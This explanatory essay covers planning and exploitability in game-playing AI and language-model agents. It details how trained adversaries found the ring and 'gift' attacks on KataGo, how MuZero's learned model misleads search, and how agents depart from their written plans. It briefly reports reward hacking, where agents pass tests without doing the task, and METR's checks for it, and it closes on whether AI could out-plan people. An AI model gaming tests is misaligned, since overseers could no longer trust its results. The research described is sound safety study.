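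*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself and did not search ahead. It won 42 of 50 counted games on the website Gravon and reached the top three in the site's rankings. At the 2023 world championship, DeepMind's program won 19 games and lost 9, and it lost most of its games against the highest-ranked opponents it faced. Former world champion Vincent de Boer had expected DeepNash to do very well at a world championship.

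Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) report these results in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*; *Nature* published a revised version in 2026. They add that most strong players had left Gravon by 2022, and that DeepNash's opponents there did not know they were facing a program with a fixed policy. Sokota and colleagues developed a rival program, Ataraxos, but their point about the opponents applies to any test of exploitability, because people are less likely to find a weakness if they don't know it will still be there in the next game.

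Ataraxos also learns from self-play. One network arranges the pieces and another chooses the moves. In games with hidden information, self-play can cycle through the same strategies, as when two rock-paper-scissors players keep switching to whatever beats the other's last choice. Sokota and colleagues limited how far each update could change the policy and added a penalty that favoured random play. They gradually relaxed the penalty and made the updates smaller as the program improved. When they relaxed the penalty too quickly, the program became predictable, stopped improving and was often easy to exploit.

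A third network estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. Before each move, Ataraxos uses it to sample possible arrangements and plays out about 1,000 continuations, each 40 moves long. It averages the estimated results for each legal move to get a value Q, and then chooses move m with probability proportional to

[ exp(Q(m)) × r(m)^0.002 × p(m)^0.02 ]^(1/0.022).

Here p is the move network's probability for the move, and r is the move's probability under nearly random play. Q runs from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If two moves have the same p and r, Ataraxos plays the one with the higher Q about 1.6 times as often when the difference in Q is 0.01, and about 94 times as often when it is 0.1.

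The search raised Ataraxos's rating from 2,095 to 2,218. When Sokota and colleagues removed p from the formula, the rating fell to 1,733, far below the 2,095 without search. The continuations assume that both sides play like Ataraxos, and without p the search relied too heavily on quirks of the move network that other opponents do not share. The estimates of hidden pieces depend on the same assumption, because the network learned them from Ataraxos's own games. Replacing them with estimates based on random play lowered the rating only to 2,148.

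More search time brings limited gains because the search imitates a single training update. Sokota and colleagues suggest borrowing ideas from Obscuro, a program that plays Fog of War chess, in which each player sees only part of the board. *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro as the first superhuman program for this game.

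Training Ataraxos took 163 million games and cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash cost between $3 million and $4.5 million to train.

In July 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. At the world championship that August, it won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

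### Beating people and being hard to exploit

Sokota and colleagues report no test of Ataraxos's exploitability, such as computing an exact or approximate best response or training another program to beat it. The closest they came was the match against Niemeijer, who knew Ataraxos would not adapt and received $100 for each win on top of his fee. He had three weeks to look for a weakness and did not find one he could use reliably. This is stronger evidence of low exploitability than DeepNash's games on Gravon, but it comes from 20 games against one person.

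In poker, programs have beaten professionals while remaining quite exploitable. Polaris, which won the 2008 match against professionals at limit hold'em, switched between five policies. Johanson and colleagues later found that a best response to each policy would win between 227 and 264 mbb/h, around five times what a strong professional aims to win. Computing a best response requires the complete policy, whereas the professionals had to infer it from the hands they saw. Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that an opponent without the complete policy could win even the 135 mbb/h available against the least exploitable program of 2010.

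High exploitability therefore matters more when opponents can study a copy of the program than when they see only a limited number of games. The code for Ataraxos is public, so other researchers could train an opponent against a fixed version of it, as they have done with superhuman Go programs.

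## Go: superhuman programs that can be beaten

Both players in Go see the whole board, so every position has a single value under perfect play, as in chess. A Go program can be exploited only because its approximations contain errors. In 2022, researchers trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human. The opponent won more than 97 percent of its games.

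### The size of the game and the strength of the program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19 × 19 board, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. Each point can be empty, black or white, which gives 3^361 arrangements, or about 10^172. Roughly one in a hundred is legal, which leaves about 10^170 positions. A complete state must also include earlier positions, because most rule sets have a "superko" rule that forbids repeating them.

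No table could hold 10^170 values. Solving only part of the game, as researchers did for checkers and Othello, looks just as infeasible. Both proofs examined more positions than the square root of the game's total, and for Go that square root is 10^85, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Like AlphaZero, KataGo learns from self-play and chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search. It plays well without knowing the exact value of each position because serious games mostly lead to positions like those in its self-play, where its estimates are good, and the search catches many of the remaining mistakes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the strongest network of mid-2022 was comparable to a top-100 European player without any search. With 4,096 simulations per move, it was much stronger than the best humans.

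Even the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, took a handicap when he played KataGo in July 2026. He won 2–1, according to the Hong Kong news report *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (信報, 2026). He started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026), a Guangzhou newspaper report, adds that Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. According to the report, Shin won the second game through ordinary good play, choosing an opening that reduced the area left to fight over and then protecting his lead.

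### Training an opponent against one program

Wang and colleagues let their opponent, which they call an adversary, run KataGo's network on any position but not read the network's weights. Anyone with a copy of the program has at least this much access. KataGo's policy stayed fixed throughout each game.

The adversary started with random weights and learned by playing KataGo instead of itself. It trained only on positions from its own turns, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. AlphaZero's search chooses the opponent's moves as it would choose its own, but the adversary's search drew them from KataGo's policy output. The adversary is therefore only an approximate best response, because its search modelled KataGo as playing without search. Simulating KataGo's full search at every step would have multiplied the computation by the number of simulations KataGo runs.

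An adversary that loses every game has little to learn from, so training began against an early version of KataGo. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, the adversary moved on to a stronger version. After reaching the strongest network, it faced versions that searched more and more, up to 131,072 simulations per move.

The first weakness the adversary found was easy to fix. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary led KataGo to pass while KataGo was still behind under the official computer scoring rules. The adversary won 99.9 percent of its games this way against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13 percent as much computation as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

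Researchers trained a new adversary against the patched program, using about 14 percent of KataGo's training computation. The adversary won all 1,048 games when patched KataGo played without search, and 95.7 percent of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the unpatched program with the same amount of search.

That result gives a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If the players take each colour equally often, a perfect player wins at least half its games against any opponent. KataGo won only 2.7 percent, so its exploitability is at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50.

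### The ring of stones

Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary makes a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a connected ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounds from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) reports that an amateur can find the right defence virtually every time. But KataGo usually plays elsewhere until the adversary can capture the whole ring, which decides the game.

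For most of such a game, KataGo's value output puts its chance of winning above 99 percent. This estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, notes that the estimate can stay high for many moves after KataGo's position has become hopeless. The prediction gap is therefore almost as large as it could be, and KataGo's estimates give its users no warning.

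### More search, other programs and human players

The adversary's win rate fell slowly as KataGo searched more, from 97 percent at 4,096 simulations per move to 82 percent at a million and 72 percent at ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million could be from about 58 to 83 percent. At ten million simulations, a single move takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer.

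Other programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary was choosing moves as if its opponent were KataGo.

People adapted the idea more successfully. One of Wang's co-authors, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each ran 100,000 simulations per move. Other players have since used the ring to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

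### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of self-play games from positions that contained rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 test games against a KataGo that ran only 32 simulations per move. But after more training against the new networks, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47 percent of games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move.

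Tseng and colleagues tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. The table gives each adversary's win rate at three levels of KataGo's search, and its total training computation as a share of the defender's. A program trained as much as the defender and in the same way should win about half the games. A share far below 100 percent means the attack took little computation compared with training the defender.

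| Defender | Adversary | Share of computation | 512 simulations | 4,096 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original ring | 10% | – | 97% | – |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring | 13% | – | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
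| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Final-round ring | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained ring | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 467% | – | – | 78% |

The 10 percent in the first row differs from Wang's 14 percent because Tseng and colleagues estimate a higher training cost for KataGo.

The "gift" adversary sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then needs to capture one back. The superko rule forbids that capture, and the adversary uses the delay to rescue a group that was almost certain to be lost. The attack works even though KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids. It doesn't involve rings, and it works less well when KataGo searches more.

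Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary against KataGo and training KataGo to resist it. In each defence round, KataGo played 18 percent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. With at least 16 simulations per move, each new version usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. But the final adversary won 42 percent of its games against the final version, even when that version ran 65,536 simulations per move. The newly trained adversary did well only when KataGo's search was limited, so the training made attacks harder. It also weakened KataGo's ordinary play, and the final version lost 66 percent of its games to the network it had started from when both ran 4,096 simulations per move.

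The last defence used a transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. Each layer of a convolutional network mainly combines information from neighbouring points, so facts about distant parts of the board have to pass through many layers. In a transformer, every point can draw on every other point in a single layer. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer entirely by self-play. It reached roughly top human level at 32,768 simulations and won two of three games against professionals, but a retrained adversary beat it in 78 percent of games. Training the adversary took more than four times as much compute in total as training the transformer, but most of that had gone into the original attack on KataGo, and the retraining alone took less compute than training the transformer.

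A network that combines convolutional and transformer layers has done better, though in an easier test. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated the two kinds of layer. They started 720 games from positions in which a ring was already forming, and the original adversary won 23.9 percent of them, compared with 70.4 percent against a purely convolutional network. They did not retrain the adversary against the new design, and KataGo's own defences had also looked effective until adversaries were retrained against them.

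### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has continued to improve. Volunteers had contributed 95 million training games to its public run by 2026, and its training site announced a very strong new network that April. The site's ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they do not show whether the weakness remains. According to the site, this method may also inflate the ratings slightly.

The project has also released transformer networks. AI Sensei, which sells game analysis that uses KataGo, says in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that they misread complicated fights less often, but it gives no results against trained adversaries. Nobody appears to have published such results for any of the 2026 networks.

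Ke Jie, the Chinese champion who lost 3–0 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017, said in an August 2026 livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb". He described playing messy moves that the program follows until it collapses, and said this works even after giving the program nine stones (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). He also said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about this method. His account fits the earlier human wins, but it includes no game records or details of which programs and versions he meant. His claim about AlphaGo is untested.

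### Why the weakness exists

KataGo's public run has produced about 4.7 billion rows of training data, each recording a position. Go has about 10^170 legal positions, so the data covers a fraction of about 10^-160 of them. For all other positions, the network's estimates depend on how well it generalises, and training checks them only if self-play reaches those positions.

Self-play can also fail to correct an error even when it reaches the relevant kind of position. Suppose KataGo's network rates a ring as safe when it isn't. The opponent in self-play is the same network, so it makes the same mistake and does not attack the ring. The ring survives to the end of the game, which appears to confirm the estimate. The two-room planner in the Tetris section had a similar problem, because it never visited the room it overvalued while its policy was to stay away.

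Search corrects an error only if it looks far enough ahead to reach positions that the network evaluates correctly. When the capture of the ring is many moves away, nearly every position the search evaluates still contains the ring, and the network makes the same mistake in each. Averaging doesn't cancel these errors because they are all in the same direction. Searching deeper also takes much more computation. If the search considered three moves in each position, going from 4,096 simulations to ten million would extend it by only about seven moves.

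Researchers disagree about why the network misjudges rings. KataGo's developer has suggested that convolutional networks learn a local procedure for deciding whether a group is safe, and that the procedure fails on large groups. For example, a procedure that added up a group's empty neighbouring points by passing totals from stone to stone might count the same points more than once if the stones formed a ring. Some evidence suggests that the closed shape itself matters. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by one stone, so that only one contained a complete ring. A few channels in the network's deep layers responded very differently to the two positions, and training on ring positions changed the same channels.

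Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a more likely cause than convolutional layers, since their transformer had the same weakness without them. They argue that playing only against an equally strong copy of itself may discourage a program from exploring, so that it judges groups by a method that fails on rings.

Neither explanation seems sufficient alone. The convolutional network that Ju and colleagues used for comparison learned from a million human games and no self-play, but it lost 70 percent of its games against the adversary. A network that mixed in transformer layers and trained on the same human games lost far less often, so the network's design appears to matter. Human games and KataGo's self-play may both contain few large rings under attack.

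KataGo has trained on many rings since 2022, but new adversaries still win with rings that differ only in size, position or the stones inside, so a shortage of training examples doesn't fully explain the weakness either. Human players find these differences trivial. The network seems to learn particular rings instead of the general rule for capturing them.

To help separate these causes, researchers could train convolutional and transformer networks on the same games and then train a new adversary against each. If network design is the main cause, attacks on the transformer should take much more compute. Researchers could also keep the network the same and replace self-play with training against a varied population of opponents, or with the method behind DeepNash, the Stratego program. If new adversaries then failed to find a ring attack, the likely cause would be training the program against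 a single copy of itself.

Finally, they could add far more kinds of ring to the training games and measure whether the computation needed to find a new attack keeps rising. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders, so this would require a less computationally intensive way to generate attacks. Wang and colleagues found that beating the 2023 networks took more training for each percentage point of win rate than beating the undefended one. They think it plausible that much more training of this kind could eventually make the computation needed to exploit KataGo prohibitive.

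### Whether the wins are only curiosities

The adversaries that beat KataGo lose to amateur players, which shows that they win by exploiting a particular flaw in KataGo, not by playing better Go. Strong players can learn the same method and still play normally against everyone else.

The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* denies that the programs are superhuman at all. That is true only if a superhuman program must never make a losing mistake that an ordinary player would avoid, a standard Tseng and colleagues call human robustness. KataGo is far above human level when judged by its average results against people who play normally. It is also highly exploitable, and even thousands of ordinary games might not reveal this.

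Go players had used KataGo to train and to analyse games since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these flaws before their adversaries found them. Finding the ring attack took 2,223 GPU-days of computing, spread over many machines. Copying it takes much less computing, because a good player can learn the method by studying the adversary's published games.

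## MuZero and language-model agents: planning with a learned model

KataGo searches with the exact rules of Go, so it can misjudge a position but always computes correctly which position follows a move. Most planners outside board games have no exact rules, so they must learn a model from experience of how the world responds to their actions, and search for a plan inside it. If the model has errors, a more extensive search is more likely to find one, because a plan that depends on an error can look better than every real alternative. Hydropower planners have a similar problem, but engineers simplified their model by hand and know what they left out. A learned model tends to be wrong wherever it had little training data, and its users may not know where that is.

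### Searching harder in a wrong model

Suppose a delivery robot can choose among eight routes. It has driven four of them, and its model correctly values these at 5, 6, 7 and 8. It has never driven the other four, whose true values are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The model values three of these correctly, but it values the route worth 0 at 12 because it omits a locked door that blocks the way.

The robot picks some routes at random, compares their predicted values and takes the best one.

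| Routes compared | Average predicted value | Average value obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 9.7 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 12.0 | 0 |

The robot does better comparing two routes than taking one at random. Comparing more than two makes its results worse, even as the predicted result of its chosen route improves, because it is more likely to find the blocked route and always chooses it when it does. When the robot compares all eight routes, its prediction gap is 12 and its optimality gap is 8.

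Random noise also makes the highest estimate too high, but averaging repeated estimates reduces noise. Averaging would not help here, because the robot could consult its model a thousand times and get 12 every time. Driving the route once would correct the model, if the robot can tolerate the failure. The robot could also search only the routes it has driven, which would earn it 8, but it would then miss any unfamiliar route that really was worth 12.

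### How MuZero plans without the rules

MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2019, matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without using the rules in its search. It also learned to play Atari video games. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that MuZero scored 713,387 in Alien, against 6,371 for a human player, but 962 in Bank Heist, where an earlier program called Ape-X scored 1,201.

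MuZero learns three functions. The representation function turns the screen or board into a list of numbers, which serves as the state. The dynamics function takes a state and an action and predicts the reward and the next state. The prediction function outputs a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. MuZero then runs Monte Carlo tree search, using the dynamics function to predict the result of each action.

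To train these functions, MuZero takes a short stretch of real play and feeds the same actions into its model. At each step, it trains the policy output as AlphaZero does and trains the reward output to predict the reward the game actually gave. It trains the value output to predict the discounted rewards from the next few real steps plus the search's estimate of the rewards after them.

MuZero's training doesn't require its model to predict the next screen, so the model can ignore details that don't affect the score. A model is value-equivalent if it predicts the right values for a given set of policies. If it did so for every policy, planning with it would be as good as planning with the real rules.

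### How wrong MuZero's model is

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how close MuZero comes to this. They trained 30 copies on Cart Pole, in which the player balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. In all three games, an action taken in a given state always has the same effect, so they could run the same sequence of actions in both the model and the real game and compare the total rewards.

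When MuZero followed its own policy, its learned model was almost exactly right over very short sequences. The error grew steadily as the sequences lengthened to ten steps, or five in Breakout, even though the model had trained on sequences of that length.

They then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other games. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its value. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because MuZero's policy became less varied and so produced less varied data.

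Most of those unlikely sequences are bad ones no sensible player would try, so errors about them might do little harm. To test policies that matter, He and colleagues used models saved early in training to evaluate the better policies that the same copy of MuZero learned later. The errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. A planner using such a model can't find the better policy by searching harder, because the model doesn't predict that the policy is better. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

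The last experiment measured how much planning the model could support. He et al. replaced the value output with random play inside the model, so that the value network could not make up for the model's errors. They ran the search with the learned model and with the real game, both with the policy output guiding it and with every action weighted equally.

Without guidance, search in the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than search in the real game, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With guidance, it beat the policy output alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than search in the real game did. In Breakout, it never beat the policy output at any number of simulations.

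Jinke He and colleagues concluded that MuZero's policy output saves time, as AlphaZero's does, and also keeps the search among actions that the model predicts well. The delivery robot similarly does better by keeping to routes it has driven. In Cart Pole, the model's prediction errors were smaller for the action sequences MuZero examined with the policy's guidance than for those it examined without it.

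The full MuZero program, which uses its value network, still scored substantially higher with search than without it throughout training. He and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Hamrick and others, which found that search helped mainly during training, by producing better data and targets. In most of the games in that study, searching during play added little once the policy had been trained, even with a large search budget. The 2023 experiments cover one algorithm on three fairly simple games, and He and colleagues warn against applying the results to programs that train their models differently.

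### Agents that plan in words

A language-model agent runs a language model in a loop. The model reads the task and the results so far, writes reasoning, and chooses an action such as running a command or clicking a link. What it has learned about the consequences of its actions is spread through its weights, with no separate table of values. If it makes a plan, the plan is a piece of text.

One way to add search is to have the agent write several plans, carry out each one separately and keep the best result. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compared this with three other ways of organising an agent's work. Search did best on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, while splitting the task into subgoals did best on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The best method sometimes differed between language models on the same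 tasks.

This kind of search tries each plan in the environment, so a plan can't succeed merely because the agent's model of the world is wrong. If a judge picks the best plan, it can still make errors. The method also needs an environment that the agent can reset, so it can't be used on a real reservoir.

### Blocksworld and PlanBench

Puzzles with exact solvers show how well language models plan as the number of states grows. In Blocksworld, the planner rearranges stacks of lettered blocks into a given pattern, moving one block at a time and only from the top of a stack. Five blocks can be arranged in 501 ways, and twelve in about 12.5 billion. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes a set of 9,132 problems with 3 to 12 blocks. A conventional planning program found solutions of 3 to 39 actions for them.

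Finding some solution in Blocksworld is easy even when the state space is large. The planner can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block. But finding the shortest solution is NP-hard, so a success rate that counts any valid plan is weak evidence of the optimality gap, here the number of unnecessary moves.

*Search, Fail, Recover* still describes standard language models as reliably failing on problems with more than a few blocks, but newer models do much better. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested several of them on four sets of planning puzzles from the PlanBench collection. One set, Mystery Blocksworld, disguises the puzzle by renaming its actions. The models worked either alone or with a method based on PDDL, a formal language for describing planning problems to a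 solver.

| Model | Alone | With the PDDL method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Much lower | 100% on three sets, over 90% on the fourth |
| Gemini 3 Flash | About 97% | About 97% |
| GPT-5 mini | 76.6% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.7% | 89.7% |

A solver can search a formal description exactly, but it solves only the problem the language model wrote down. If the model leaves out a rule, the solver can return a plan that is perfect for that description but fails in the actual puzzle. The method helped the weaker models most consistently and made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Flash, which was already close to the maximum.

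Larger puzzles leave more room for improvement. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) includes Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, which can be arranged in more than 10^1,000 ways. Nobody appears to have published PlanBench scores for the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., June 2025) reported that the accuracy of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

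Critics suspected that the models had run out of room to write their answers. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move came much too early for a lack of room to explain it. With eight disks it came at around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks usually within the first 100 of 1,023 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also found that performance worsened beyond about eight disks, but it criticised the original study for including some unsolvable puzzles.

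*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the length of a solution is a poor measure of its difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule gives the best move. The player alternates between shifting the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that leaves that disk in place. With eight disks, the puzzle has only 3^8 = 6,561 arrangements, so any computer could store a table of them all.

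As in chess endings, small error rates add up over a long puzzle, even for a player who knows the rule. If each move had a 99.9 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the player would complete 77 percent of eight-disk puzzles, 36 percent of ten-disk puzzles and under 2 percent of twelve-disk puzzles. The models in the study made mistakes much sooner than this, but the example shows that a small, constant error rate can cause a seemingly sudden collapse in completion rates as puzzles get longer.

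The critics also asked models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. In preliminary tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy, in under 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The recursive program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have remembered it, which matters for studying how they reason but doesn't make the moves less correct. An agent that can run code could have solved the puzzle in 2025, even though the same model failed when it had to write out every move.

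### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests agents on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. Its paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold per year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news outlet The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

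These are hours of human work, not hours that an agent spends working. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first attempt most of the tasks, and their average time becomes the length of the task. METR then fits a curve to each agent's results. In a simple form, the agent's chance of completing a task of length t is

1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when t = h, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. If h is 40 hours and b is 1, the agent completes 80 percent of tasks that take people 10 hours.

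The horizon depends heavily on the choice of tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and its agents do worse on messier ones. The people who set the times also lack the background knowledge of someone who already works on a project. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. But the newest models improved at this task from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

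Faisal adds that most human times for the newer tasks are estimates. The article also reports that the writer and investor Ramez Naam used internal company data to calculate the horizon for real work at an 80 percent success rate. He got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, less than a thirtieth of what one would expect from METR's chart. This is a second-hand account of one person's calculation, but it agrees with METR's warning that horizons vary by orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

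Statisticians have also checked the method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the uncertainty in how long tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

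A time horizon compares an agent's success with the time people need, so even an accurate one does not measure the optimality gap, which depends on the best possible policy. Two agents that repair the same set of programs have equal time horizons, even if one writes short, fast code and the other writes code that barely passes the tests. An agent could also have a long horizon and a large optimality gap, if a perfect planner would do far better than skilled people. Nor does the horizon measure how many steps an agent looks ahead, since an agent may complete a long task by making one sensible decision after another.

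### Written plans compared with actions

An agent's written plan looks like a description of its policy, and users may assume the agent will follow it. Oota and colleagues tested this assumption by having three language models write plans, then giving each plan to an ordinary agent loop that used the model that wrote it. They counted a plan as followed only if the agent carried out every step they could check, in the stated order, though it could take extra actions in between.

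The table shows the percentage of plans that DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed. It had the best overall result of the three on every set of tasks. Mind2Web and WebArena test agents on websites.

| Tasks | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27 | 37 | 21 | 0 (few plans) |
| Mind2Web | 45 | 39 | 31 | 10 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25 | 26 | 16 | 21 |
| WebArena | 68 | 69 | 64 | 45 |

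Overall figures for the three models ranged from 12 to 68 percent. Longer plans generally did worse, partly because the agent had more chances to miss a step.

Following the plan can greatly improve results. When Oota and colleagues used software to enforce the plan's structure, the success rate rose from 48 to 92 percent on ALFWorld, but only from 36 to 44 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied human-written plans for a programming agent, using 21,120 runs across four language models. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and check the patch. All four models succeeded less often without the plan, but they often departed from it when they had it. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction step on easy bugs and kept closer to the plan on hard ones. Its failed runs followed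 the plan slightly more closely than its successful ones, although that difference could be due to chance.

Departing from the plan can therefore be the better choice. Without a plan, each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with one. Some of these successes were luck, since agents behave differently from run to run. Liu and colleagues repeated the runs, and in the cases where the result was the same, the standard plan had led the agent to write a faulty test, and the agent then kept changing its patch to pass that test. How accurately a plan predicts an agent's actions does not determine whether it improves the result.

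Oota and colleagues used fairly small models with downloadable weights, and the 2026 programming study used models older than the current leaders. Neither study therefore shows how well the strongest current models follow their own plans.

### Mistakes and different goals

When an agent departs from its plan or does badly, it may have made a mistake, or it may be pursuing a different goal. You often can't tell which from its actions alone. For example, the workshop controller that keeps running a worn machine might aim to earn the most over both weeks but look only one week ahead, or it might look two weeks ahead but count only this week's earnings. Either way it would take the same action in every state, so nobody could tell the difference by watching the workshop.

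An experiment could tell the two controllers apart by having both look one week further ahead. The one with the two-week goal would start servicing worn machines in week 1, and the other would change nothing. This test is less reliable for an agent with a learned model, because more search can also make an agent with the right goal do worse, as it did for the delivery robot.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested language models in simple grid worlds described in text. The researchers estimated what each model believed about its situation from its own reports and from activity inside the network, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each action. Models sometimes failed even though they had the information they needed, which suggests a fault in turning information into action. The researchers acknowledge that their measurements don't identify the cause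 of each failure.

When Liu and colleagues removed the reproduction step from the plan, DeepSeek-R1 appeared to skip most of the remaining steps too. The logs contained 349 runs in which it had written its commands in the wrong format until the system stopped it. This was a malfunction and doesn't suggest that the model had another goal.

Reward hacking, in which an agent earns a passing score without doing the task as intended, is better evidence of a different goal, because it can take skill to find a way around a test. METR searches for such runs with software and by hand, and human reviewers decide whether to change the score. But a consistent pattern of failure isn't enough to show a different goal. KataGo, for example, repeatedly loses its rings of stones, although its training rewarded only winning.

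When Liu and colleagues repeated the standard plan to the agent every five steps, all four models fixed more bugs. The reminder added no new information or reward, so at least some of the earlier failures probably happened because the agent lost track of the plan in a long record of commands and error messages.

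## Whether intractability caps what an advanced AI could plan

Some skeptics of AI risk argue that good planning is so hard that even a very advanced AI could not plan much better than people do. The strongest version of the argument is that near-optimal planning takes exponential time in the worst case, and the real world has far more variables than any game. Prediction errors also grow with the horizon, so a long plan can fail even if it is the best one the planner's model allows. If the argument is right, a machine could not defeat people by making plans too deep for them to follow.

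### How much lookahead extra computing power buys

The table shows how many steps ahead a planner can search if it examines every possible sequence.

| Sequences examined | Steps ahead, 3 options per step | Steps ahead, 30 options per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 12 | 4 |
| 10^9 | 18 | 6 |
| 10^12 | 25 | 8 |
| 10^15 | 31 | 10 |

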